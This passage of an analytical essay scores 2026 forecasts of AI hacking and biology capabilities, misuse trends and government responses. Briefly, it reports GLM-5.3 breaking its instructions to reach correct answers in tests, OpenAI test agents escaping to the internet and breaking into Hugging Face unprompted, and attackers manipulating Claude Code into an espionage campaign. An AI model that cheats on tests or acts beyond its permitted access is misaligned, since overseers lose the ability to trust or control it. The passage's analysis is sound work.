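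But "similar" is again a loose description. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) uses the more careful "nears". Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on CyberGym, but well behind it at building attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent on ExploitBench, against 78 percent for Mythos 5, and completed 130 ExploitGym tasks, against 247. Mythos Preview had completed 157 ExploitGym tasks in the spring, though perhaps under different conditions.

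On Epoch AI's index, the gap between open-weight and closed models is wider than AISI's figure suggests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months before its release. That was before April, so by this measure no open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview when Anthropic said one had.

Some of GLM-5.3's results may also overstate its abilities. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests by the security company Irregular in which the model carried out multi-stage attacks but also broke its instructions. A tester who counts answers the model got by breaking its instructions will conclude too soon that a rival has caught up.

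Open-weight models are clearly getting better at hacking, though the timing is uncertain. GLM-5.2 was the best of them in June. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, beat it in CAISI's testing, and GLM-5.3 had been released by September.

### Zero Energy

After April, AISI needed harder tests. Its earlier ranges contained a weak path that the designers had planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted path. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and took five months to design, build and secure.

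Models solved AISI's hardest cyber test the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The quickest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

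AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on 1 December, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected a solution until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, so the expectation was wrong by at least seven weeks. The error was probably larger, because GPT-6 Astra already existed in September and the expected date could have been any month of 2027.

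The models had some help, as AISI's caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) show. The developer's safeguards were off, and the range had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI agents responding to the attack. One important Windows defence was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

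That mistake matters for scoring the forecast, because AISI presumably expected the range to last as it had designed it, and the models attacked an easier version. The mistake can't fully explain the results, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and made no progress. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved them.

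Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious about the same model. It found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 percent on evasion, up from 51 percent. Because the models have improved much less at avoiding detection than at breaking in, a range with alert defenders might have lasted longer than Zero Energy did.

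### Forecasts that came true on time, or may prove too early

OpenAI has the best claim to a timely warning. Its framework has two upper levels of hacking ability, "High" and "Critical". A model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating because the model's early test results were so strong. AISI later said that the Zero Energy results supported a Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

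This forecast was easier than the others because OpenAI only had to judge what a model it already had could do. A "cannot rule out" warning is also very hard to get wrong. Still, OpenAI gave the warning before release and named a capability level that outsiders could test for.

Alex Stamos, who is outside these units, also made a sensible forecast. He estimated that open-weight models would catch up at finding flaws in six months, which meant October. In August, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws it had identified in 269 open-source projects. The list does not prove that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 finds flaws as well as Mythos Preview, and AISLE's results suggest that smaller open models were already quite good at it.

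Forecasts that predicted capabilities too early are harder to find. The best candidate is from Anthropic as a company, which told the White House's science office to expect "powerful AI" by early 2027, a date that has not yet arrived. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how hard this forecast will be to score, because Redwood had to decide for itself which work such a system could automate. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. The warning can't be shown to be too early because "months" sets no end date.

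| Forecast | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: task length doubles every 8 months, later 4.7 | Continuous | April's models beat both rates | Too late |
| Graham: rivals match Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 | GPT-5.5 matched an early version in April | Too late by about 5 months, or reasonable on Epoch AI's index |
| Anthropic's team: comparable models widely available in 6 to 12 months | November 2026 to May 2027 | GLM-5.3 was out by September | Too late, if GLM-5.3 is comparable |
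| AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months, applied to Mythos Preview | August to November 2026 | The same | On time, if GLM-5.3 is comparable |
| Stamos: open-weight models catch up at finding flaws in 6 months | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 did well in August | Roughly on time |
| OpenAI: Astra may be Critical | On release | AISI's tests supported the rating | On time |
| AISI: Zero Energy lasts until 2027 | 2027 | Models solved it in November 2026 | Too late by at least 7 weeks |
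| Fabian of Google: open-weight models match August's best in 6 to 12 months | February to August 2027 | – | Not yet due |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | – | Not yet due |

### Whether outsiders did better

This table shows little sign that developers and government testers forecast AI capabilities better than outsiders, though they should, because they see models before the public does. Outsiders have also made large mistakes.

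The worst forecasting error was in biology, and it was far larger than any unit's error about hacking. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect it before 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, the group behind the test, and found that a model OpenAI had released in April 2025, only months after the forecasts, had already done it. Neither specialist knowledge of biology nor a strong forecasting record helped people see how good the models had become.

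In a 2024 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Google DeepMind researchers tested their own models on persuasion, hacking and other worrying skills. They also commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when a model would first score highly on the tests. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the skill. This is close to what a good scoring system needs, because the people who built the tests did not also make the forecasts. To score all the forecasts, somebody has to keep running the same tests on new models until 2029.

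AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public, had more encouraging results. Around the end of 2024, it asked about 400 people to predict AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025, including scores on a hacking test. Their typical forecasts were fairly close, although the leading developers' revenue grew much faster than the respondents expected. The respondents were volunteers interested in the subject, and they had to predict only one year ahead, using trends they could see in published graphs.

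Trends from outside the units also did reasonably well. AISI calculates that METR's results imply a steady doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. Software is a broader skill than hacking, but the two are closely related. Assuming in November 2025 that they would advance at the same rate would have been more accurate than AISI's estimate at the time, which was a doubling time of eight months. By February, AISI's estimate was close to METR's. Epoch AI's trend, however, missed Mythos Preview by seven months, as any outside trend was bound to while the unexpected advance was known only inside Anthropic.

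Nobody has asked a unit and a group of outsiders the same questions on the same day, so their forecasts can't be compared fairly. A unit clearly knows more than outsiders about the model in its own laboratory. In January, for example, outsiders had no way of knowing how good Mythos Preview would be. But there is no evidence that units predict the next model's capabilities, or when a rival will catch up, better than somebody who extends a published trend.

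### Why so many forecasts were too late

A curve fitted to past results will lag when progress speeds up. Suppose, in a made-up example, that task length doubles every eight months for a year and then every four months for a year. That is four and a half doublings in two years, or one every 5.3 months on average. An analyst who extends this average will expect just under fivefold growth in the third year, but growth will be eightfold if the recent pace continues, even without speeding up further.

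The advance in AI capabilities in April 2026 was unusually large, and it went beyond hacking. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyzes Anthropic's scores for general ability, which rose by about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, or more than eight if estimated from the slopes of the fitted lines. AISI said in the spring that it could not tell a one-off jump from a new, faster trend. In December it said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow. This is weak support for the faster trend, because AISI had no Zero Energy results for the spring's models and so cannot compare April and November on the same scale.

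Tests also take time to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks that models can complete roughly doubles in that period. If a designer aims for a range twice as hard as current models can manage, models will therefore be able to solve it at about the time it is finished. To get a year of use from a range that takes five months to build, the designer would have to aim about 12 times beyond current models, and it is hard to judge difficulty that far beyond what any model has done.

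AISI's task collection had too few hard tests, the shortage that Bova and colleagues modelled. The jump was too large for AISI to miss, but the shortage kept it from measuring how large.

Anthropic's error about its rivals had a different cause. Its staff could not test OpenAI's unreleased models. A company may also like to think that its lead is long. But Anthropic was trying to hurry defenders, and a long lead made its warning less urgent, so it is not obvious whether a longer or shorter estimate would have served the company better.

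The forecasts in the table that were too late are also less independent than they look. The same few months of rapid progress overtook AISI's doubling times and both of Anthropic's estimates, and continued progress then overtook Zero Energy. Counting these misses separately counts one surprise several times. If progress had slowed in 2026, most of these forecasts, made by the same people with the same methods, would probably have been too early.

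Publicity also makes the pattern of late forecasts look stronger than it is, because a test that models solve early gets more coverage than one that stays unsolved as expected. AISI and the minister mentioned their expectations for Zero Energy only after models had solved it. If it had stayed unsolved until 2027, the public might never have learned that there was a forecast. Suppose a unit makes 30 private forecasts, and ten give a date that is too late, ten give one that is too early, and ten are about right. If newspapers report eight of the late forecasts and one from each of the other groups, readers will think the unit's forecasts are too late 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is a third.

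Selecting surprising results can't explain everything, because AISI calculates its doubling time from every leading model it tests, Epoch AI indexes models whether or not they are surprising, and both found the jump in April. But Epoch AI's straight line had also fitted the previous year's models well enough, so for most of 2025 a forecaster who extended it would have been about right and attracted no attention. Before first using each new range, AISI could publish its estimate of the chance that a model will solve it by a stated date, which would help show how much of its lateness is real.

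## Whether capability in a test predicts misuse in the world

An official could forecast perfectly what AI models will be able to do and still not know whether anyone will use them to attack a hospital. Supporters of offensive units think a test result is the earliest sign of misuse anyone will get. Opponents think test results predict misuse poorly, because whether an attack happens depends mostly on factors other than the model.

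### Capability or intent

Military planners have long preferred to watch a rival's capability rather than its intent, because a ruler can decide overnight to use an army that took years to build. A country that waits for proof of hostile intent will prepare too late. Israel's analysts made this mistake in 1973, when they saw the Egyptian army massing but relied on an outdated idea of what Sadat wanted.

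In hacking, AI has nearly reversed the pattern the argument assumes, in which capability changes more slowly than intent. Ransomware gangs have wanted money from hospitals for years, and the NCSC doubts that AI will fundamentally change what hostile groups want, but a gang can download a much better model in an afternoon. Capability is still worth watching, but now because it changes faster than intent.

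People on the other side say that skill, money, organisation and motive decide who attacks. They often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of members, including trained scientists, and a lot of money. In the early 1990s it tried several times to kill people with biological weapons but always failed. It did make a nerve agent, which it used to kill 13 people on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. A purer product could have killed far more. For a 2011 CNAS study, Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members and stressed how much the cult had lacked the practical knowledge that comes only from doing the work.

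But supporters of capability testing can also cite this case, because the cult had motive and money but lacked capability. For AI, the question is whether a model can supply the kind of capability the cult lacked. A model can explain why a procedure failed, but it can't give a group practical skill or a sensible leader.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they can use a new ability. They also think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. An email that asks someone to open an attachment may be harmless or part of a fraud, and an email filter is better placed to detect the fraud than the model that wrote the email.

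This account of slow adoption fits a hospital better than a criminal gang. Much of the delay comes from regulation, liability and safety checks, which a gang doesn't have. It does have other obstacles, such as members who can't tell when a model's code is wrong.

A capability test should predict misuse better when many people want to do harm but lack the skill. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 criminals want to attack hospitals and 50 have the skill. A model that gives the skill to another 150 could quadruple the number of attackers without changing anyone's intent. If only 60 people wanted to attack and 50 of them already could, the same model would add ten at most. A test of hacking ability should therefore predict misuse fairly well, since plenty of people want to steal and lack the skill. A test of biological knowledge should predict it less well because very few people want to start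 an epidemic, although one success could do far more damage.

### From test results to real attacks

Hacking is the only area with enough recorded misuse to compare with the tests.

| Date | Tests and warnings | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic's red team reports "early warning" signs in hacking | – |
| September 2025 | – | Anthropic detects a largely automated espionage campaign |
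| April 2026 | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend | – |
| June 2026 | The Five Eyes alliance warns that AI will transform hacking within months | – |
| September 2026 | A British official expects AI-enabled attacks to grow | No rise yet to match the record number of patches |
| November 2026 | NCSC's chief expects an "unprecedented rise" in incidents | NCSC reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |

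Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into trying to break into about 30 organisations, and a few of the attempts succeeded. The agent ran commands, stole passwords and made tactical decisions, and people stepped in only at a few key moments.

The red team had seen early signs six months earlier, which looks like a success for testing, but it had also played down the immediate national security risk. The attackers were also a well-resourced state group, as people who emphasise skill and organisation would expect.

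Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the account holders used AI for preparation, such as writing malware. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5 percent, used it for the harder task of moving around inside a network they had already entered. Over the year, attackers shifted towards using AI in such later stages. The share of attackers that Anthropic's scoring system rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

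The study also weakens the claim that skill decides who attacks. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, because the model was doing much of the technical work. Skill still mattered, since the most dangerous attackers had built software around the model that let it carry out successive stages of an attack with little help.

These figures come from one company's customers, and only from those it caught and had enough detail about. Better detection could explain part of the rise in risk ratings. Anyone who had switched to an open-weight model would be missing, since there is no account to ban.

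*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, is more sceptical about the same period. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89 percent more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most relied on existing methods. CrowdStrike expected moderately skilled groups to gain most, because they know enough to check a model's work but used to lack the staff for large operations. Less skilled criminals often failed to notice the model's mistakes, and two ransomware families shared an encryption flaw because they came from the same AI-generated template. The breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 fits this pattern. One capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work across hundreds of servers, but personally directed every stage.

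### The rise in autumn 2026

As late as 3 November, officials had seen no rise in the exploitation of software flaws to match the surge in patches, according to Martin. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The two November statements may be about different things, since the earlier one concerned newly discovered flaws and the later one attacks that use AI. The rise may also have begun before officials could see it. Victims can take weeks to notice a break-in and longer to report it, so a month or two with few reported attacks after a new model appears is weak evidence that nobody is misusing it.

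If the jump in April's models led to the rise in September, a defender who started preparing in April had about five months, but the hospitals in the invented case needed six.

That link is plausible but unproven. The NCSC gave no figures, and AI-assisted attacks can become more common without more people being harmed. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a month and use AI in five of them. If they start using it in 30 of the 100, AI-assisted attacks have risen sixfold, but the number of victims is the same. The reports from many sectors suggest that total attacks have risen too, but only a count of all attacks could show by how much.

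### Whether the units had warned of this kind of misuse

The attackers of autumn 2026 used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run an attack largely by itself. They paired these with cheap open-weight models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen.

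Anthropic's warning in April had been mainly about a different danger, a model that finds unknown flaws and builds attacks from them. CSIS cautioned after the announcement that defenders who concentrated on that danger risked "preparing for the wrong fight", which was the better advice for the autumn's attacks.

Other work by the units was closer to the attacks that occurred. AISI's earlier ranges tested whether a model could link ordinary weaknesses into a complete attack. AISI had also been tracking open-weight models, which turned out to be one of the attackers' main sources of models. Fabian of Google had argued in August that criminals who want volume and speed would tolerate clumsy agents. The NCSC found that the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future ones may be stealthier.

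Calling the April warning a false alarm would be premature, since the repairs that followed may have prevented some attacks. Attacks through unknown flaws are also harder to notice than crude attacks through familiar ones, so officials will tend to see the crude attacks first.

Critics of offensive work can point out that defenders designed this type of software for red teams. That is better evidence of leakage than anything from the secret American biodefence projects. But the tools came from the wider security industry, not from the AI units, and the NCSC thinks a typical attacker could already get everything in them. The attackers gained speed, persistence and low cost.

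The NCSC watches both capability and misuse. A week after stressing how familiar the attacks were, it responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It treated progress in the models as a reason for every organisation to reconsider its risk, although no criminal had yet done in a real network what the models did on that range.

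### Scoring the NCSC's forecasts

The NCSC is the best source of misuse forecasts that can be scored, because it publishes them with dates and a fixed scale of probability words. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent and "almost certain" means at least 95 percent. The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looks two years ahead, in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025.

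| Forecast | Likelihood given | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | Criminals used AI widely, but serious incidents rose and then fell | Very hard to score |
| 2024: attackers achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | The largely automated espionage campaign came in September 2025 | Probably right |
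| 2024: AI gives novices no help in moving through a network | None given | By March 2026, Anthropic saw AI doing such work for less sophisticated attackers | Probably wrong by the end |
| 2025: AI mostly improves existing methods up to 2027 | Highly likely | The attacks of autumn 2026 used familiar weaknesses | Right so far |
| 2025: skilled criminals get round safeguards and sell AI tools as a service | Highly likely | Illegal resellers and subscription tools appeared | Right |
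| 2025: somebody develops fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Depends on the wording |

The most confident forecast is the hardest to check. By late 2024, NCSC (2024) was already reporting that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but NCSC had made the forecast itself, so its report was not independent confirmation. The 2024 assessment did identify a rise in the number, complexity and damage of attacks as a sign that attackers had learned to use AI effectively.

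The number of serious incidents is a bad indicator of AI misuse because dozens of other things affect it, including how the NCSC classifies incidents. The NCSC recorded 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the next. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports 80 for the year to August 2026. If these counts tracked attackers' ability to use AI, that ability would have risen in 2025 and fallen in 2026, which is the opposite of what Anthropic saw in its banned accounts.

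Whether the NCSC's forecast about full automation was wrong depends on which attacks count. The espionage campaign was not fully automated, because people still made a few key decisions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face with nobody directing them to, so on a literal reading the event has happened. But no hostile person was involved, and the NCSC was writing about what skilled attackers would do. The forecast was therefore too cautious about capability but may still hold for misuse. If "unlikely" means 30 percent, the Brier score is a poor 0.49 if the Hugging Face attack counts, and a good 0.09 if it doesn't and no other attack qualifies before the forecast's deadline.

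Overall, the NCSC predicted the kind of misuse well and its pace less well. It correctly forecast that attackers would mostly do familiar things faster, and an official who had acted on this would have spent money on patches and passwords, which were the defences needed against the autumn's attacks. The forecasts were also fairly safe, since most attackers had always preferred the easiest method that worked. To its credit, the NCSC also said in its 2025 assessment that technical surprise was likely.

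In its November 2026 annual review, it said attackers were highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It also thought China, Russia and other states were highly likely to be routinely using AI in hacking by then to pursue their geopolitical aims. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure and thought it highly likely that China intends to. An offensive unit could not learn that from a test, and the judgement presumably draws on secret intelligence. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, which covers a lecture by the NCSC's head, adds a forecast that attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

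The forecast about known flaws may already be coming true, two years early. The others will be hard to score unless the NCSC defines its terms. "AI-powered malware" could mean malicious software that a model helped to write, which criminals have had for years, or software that uses a model while it runs. CSIS describes a Russian group that has already tried the second kind, without much benefit. The NCSC also gives no number for "routinely", and "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year.

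### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described about 20 kinds of misuse that its 26 authors considered plausible within five years, so by early 2023. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only demonstrations by security researchers. The authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

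The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence (2018) described scenarios for the next five years. It gave no probabilities and said the scenarios were not definitive forecasts, so it is fair to judge them only on whether they pointed in the right direction. Some did, and the threats they described appeared within the five years. Criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive in 2019, and a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender circulated in March 2022. Governments were already automating surveillance. Personalised scam emails written by AI became easy to produce only when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, near the end of the period. Automated discovery of software flaws became a serious concern in 2026, about three years after the period ended.

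The physical scenarios have been the least accurate. In one invented story, a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister. Armed groups used more drones, but people mostly flew them, and terrorists did not take up autonomous robots in those five years. Misuse came sooner where an attacker needed only software. Brundage and colleagues had partly anticipated this when they noted that software spreads more easily than hardware.

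Their general prediction has proved more accurate than their individual scenarios. They expected AI to let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, but eight years later the NCSC was still seeing mainly familiar ones.

### Uplift in biology

Biology has no comparable series of real attacks to check the warnings against, so researchers measure uplift in experiments. They usually assign people at random to use the internet with or without an AI model, and compare how well the two groups do.

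OpenAI published an early study of this kind in January 2024 and described it as part of an early-warning system. RAND published another the same month. Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Two larger studies followed in early 2026, one by the research group Active Site and the other by the data company Scale AI with SecureBio.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
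| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students; neither gain was statistically significant |
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams playing attackers | A written attack plan | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Eight to ten people in each group | A written plan, in up to two days | Average score of 63 percent with Claude Opus 4, against 25 percent without |
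| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Practical laboratory work | 5.2 percent finished the core tasks with AI, against 6.6 percent without |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Novices | Biology problems on a computer | About four times as accurate with AI |

The benefit grew quickly in written tests as models improved, but it was much smaller in a laboratory. In Active Site's trial in the summer of 2025, four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from slightly less likely to more than twice as likely.

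So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best. So it is good evidence that written tests overstated how much that generation of models could help a novice, but it doesn't show that the models of late 2026 are harmless.

Capability in a test can fail to predict misuse partly because a harmful project has many stages. Suppose a project has five stages and a group has a 50 percent chance of getting through each, so its overall chance is about 3 percent. A model that makes one stage certain raises this only to 6 percent, however well it does in a test of that stage. A model that raises every stage to 80 percent gives the group a 33 percent chance. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that several stages were weak at once. A unit therefore learns more from testing the whole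 sequence with harmless materials than from a very high score on one stage.

Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Violet Teaming in Practice*, tried a cheaper approach. They asked small groups of experts to imagine AI tools for monitoring disease outbreaks, then to play well-resourced attackers deciding whether those tools would help them. The groups thought that using the tools to design a harmful agent would make their plan slower and more complicated, and that an attacker would gain more by corrupting the monitoring system so that it raised false alarms. This was one workshop on hypothetical tools, with only about an hour for discussion in each session, so it provides little evidence about chatbots. But the groups identified a kind of misuse that a test of biological knowledge would have missed.

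### Dangers that nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse, including filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. The company said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these protections, though it had not concluded that it was. Two months later OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

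This was reasonable, since even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify a modest cost. Suppose the filters cost £10 million a year and would prevent an attack costing £10 billion. The developer should install them if it thinks the model adds more than one chance in 1,000 of such an attack each year. It should make the same decision whether it puts that chance at one in 500 or one in five, so an outsider who sees only the decision can't tell what probability to score.

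Even if the developers had published probabilities, these would be hard to check. If no attack follows, the model may have been harmless, the filters may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Even without filters, attacks are so rare that it would take a very long time to tell whether the model was dangerous. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1 percent if the model is harmless and 2 percent if it is dangerous. A year without an attack is then almost equally likely either way, and someone who began undecided would need about 68 such years in a row to think the model twice as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

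An attack would not settle the question either, unless investigators could show that the attacker had used a model and would have failed without one. The evidence about Aum Shinrikyo's failures came partly from prison interviews with its members years later.

Open-weight models may provide some evidence sooner, because the best of them are now more capable overall than the model Anthropic decided to protect. If several years pass without a serious attempt that used one, that would suggest the fear about the models of 2025 was exaggerated, but the evidence would be weak if such attempts are as rare as the calculation assumes.

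Before the next laboratory trial, a developer could also publish its estimate of how many novices will finish the work with its newest model and how many without it. Comparing that estimate with the result would test whether the developer's staff can predict uplift, although it would still not show how many people want to use that uplift.

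## Whether warnings lead to action

A forecast of uplift protects people only if somebody acts on it. Governments often do little even with a very good warning, as happened before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### Ukraine in 2022

In late 2021 American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia would probably invade Ukraine. According to the former intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief, they identified the likely timing and plausible plans of attack, and the government declassified evidence at a pace rarely seen before. The director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver the warning in person. The public, the allies and Russia all knew what the Americans expected, whereas in 1941 only a handful of officials could read the decoded Japanese messages.

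The United States correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, but not everybody believed it. French and German officials doubted that Vladimir Putin would start such a costly war, and false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had left many Europeans wary of American intelligence. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, played down the danger in public, partly because he feared causing panic and damaging the economy.

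Even governments that believed the warning held back. They planned sanctions before the invasion but imposed the most important ones only afterwards, and greatly increased weapons deliveries only once the war had begun. There were useful exceptions, such as the roughly 2,000 light anti-tank missiles that Britain sent in January 2022. American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, which gave them less reason to send heavier weapons. They had predicted the invasion but underestimated the defenders' resistance, the kind of mistake that net assessment is meant to prevent.

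The officer also describes a success at a large company, where the officer's own team predicted the start of the invasion to within a day and the company moved its people in time. The company had an easier job than a government, though, because it only had to look after its own staff. A government that imposed sanctions early would have hurt its own economy over an invasion that might not happen.

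The officer gives three reasons why correct warnings are not acted on: people fear blame for a false alarm, few leaders have practised turning a probability into a decision, and usually no single office is responsible for turning warnings into preventive action. The officer would give that responsibility to a named person, rehearse the decisions beforehand, and have senior leaders defend subordinates who acted sensibly on a warning even if the threat did not materialise.

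### What followed the AI warnings of 2026

Few of the people who received the main AI warnings of 2026 dismissed them outright, but their power to act varied greatly.

| Finding or warning | Who could act | First response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview can build complete attacks | Anthropic | Withheld it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations on 7 April | None, since Anthropic acted before release |
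| Agents in OpenAI's tests reach the internet in May | OpenAI | Paused training after the break-in of July | About two months |
| Researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards | The US government and Anthropic | Export controls and withdrawal on 12 June | Three days after release |
| The Five Eyes alliance warns in June that AI will transform hacking within months | Governments, software makers and anyone who runs a network | Britain announced new measures on 12 October | About four months |
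| GLM-5.3 is highly capable at hacking | Z.ai | Delayed publishing the parameters by two weeks in August | None, since Z.ai acted before release |
| Models solve AISI's hardest range by 13 November | Anyone with systems on the internet | The NCSC published advice on 1 December | 18 days |

Apart from OpenAI's response, the fastest came where one organisation controlled the model. A developer can withhold or withdraw a closed model in an evening, but repairing thousands of hospital computers takes months.

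### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview might be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let organisations such as Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco use the model to search their own software for flaws. Willison, an independent developer, supported the restriction the day it was announced (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

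Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in less than two months. The company said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing them, and that it would gradually shift its support towards that work.

The White House soon became involved in deciding who could use the model. When it met Anthropic on 17 April, it was seeking wider access for the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it was opposing Anthropic's plan to give the model to more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*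 mentions security concerns and officials' belief that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. A government that wants to use a scarce model has a reason unrelated to security to limit other people's access.

On 2 June, after several weeks of discussions that included the government, Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Some were in power, water and healthcare, which the first group had barely covered. If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable to Mythos Preview and Z.ai kept to its timetable, an unguarded rival arrived about 20 weeks after 7 April. The new members had already missed eight of those weeks when the extension was announced, and they still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start. The White House's opposition accounts for at most five of the eight weeks.

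The programme suited the danger Anthropic had warned about but was less useful against the cruder attacks of autumn 2026. It was also small, given that Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need such tools. But many of the partners maintain software that others rely on, so one repair can protect millions of people if users install it.

Anthropic has kept the restriction for later versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says only a small set of vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1.

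### The withdrawal of Fable 5

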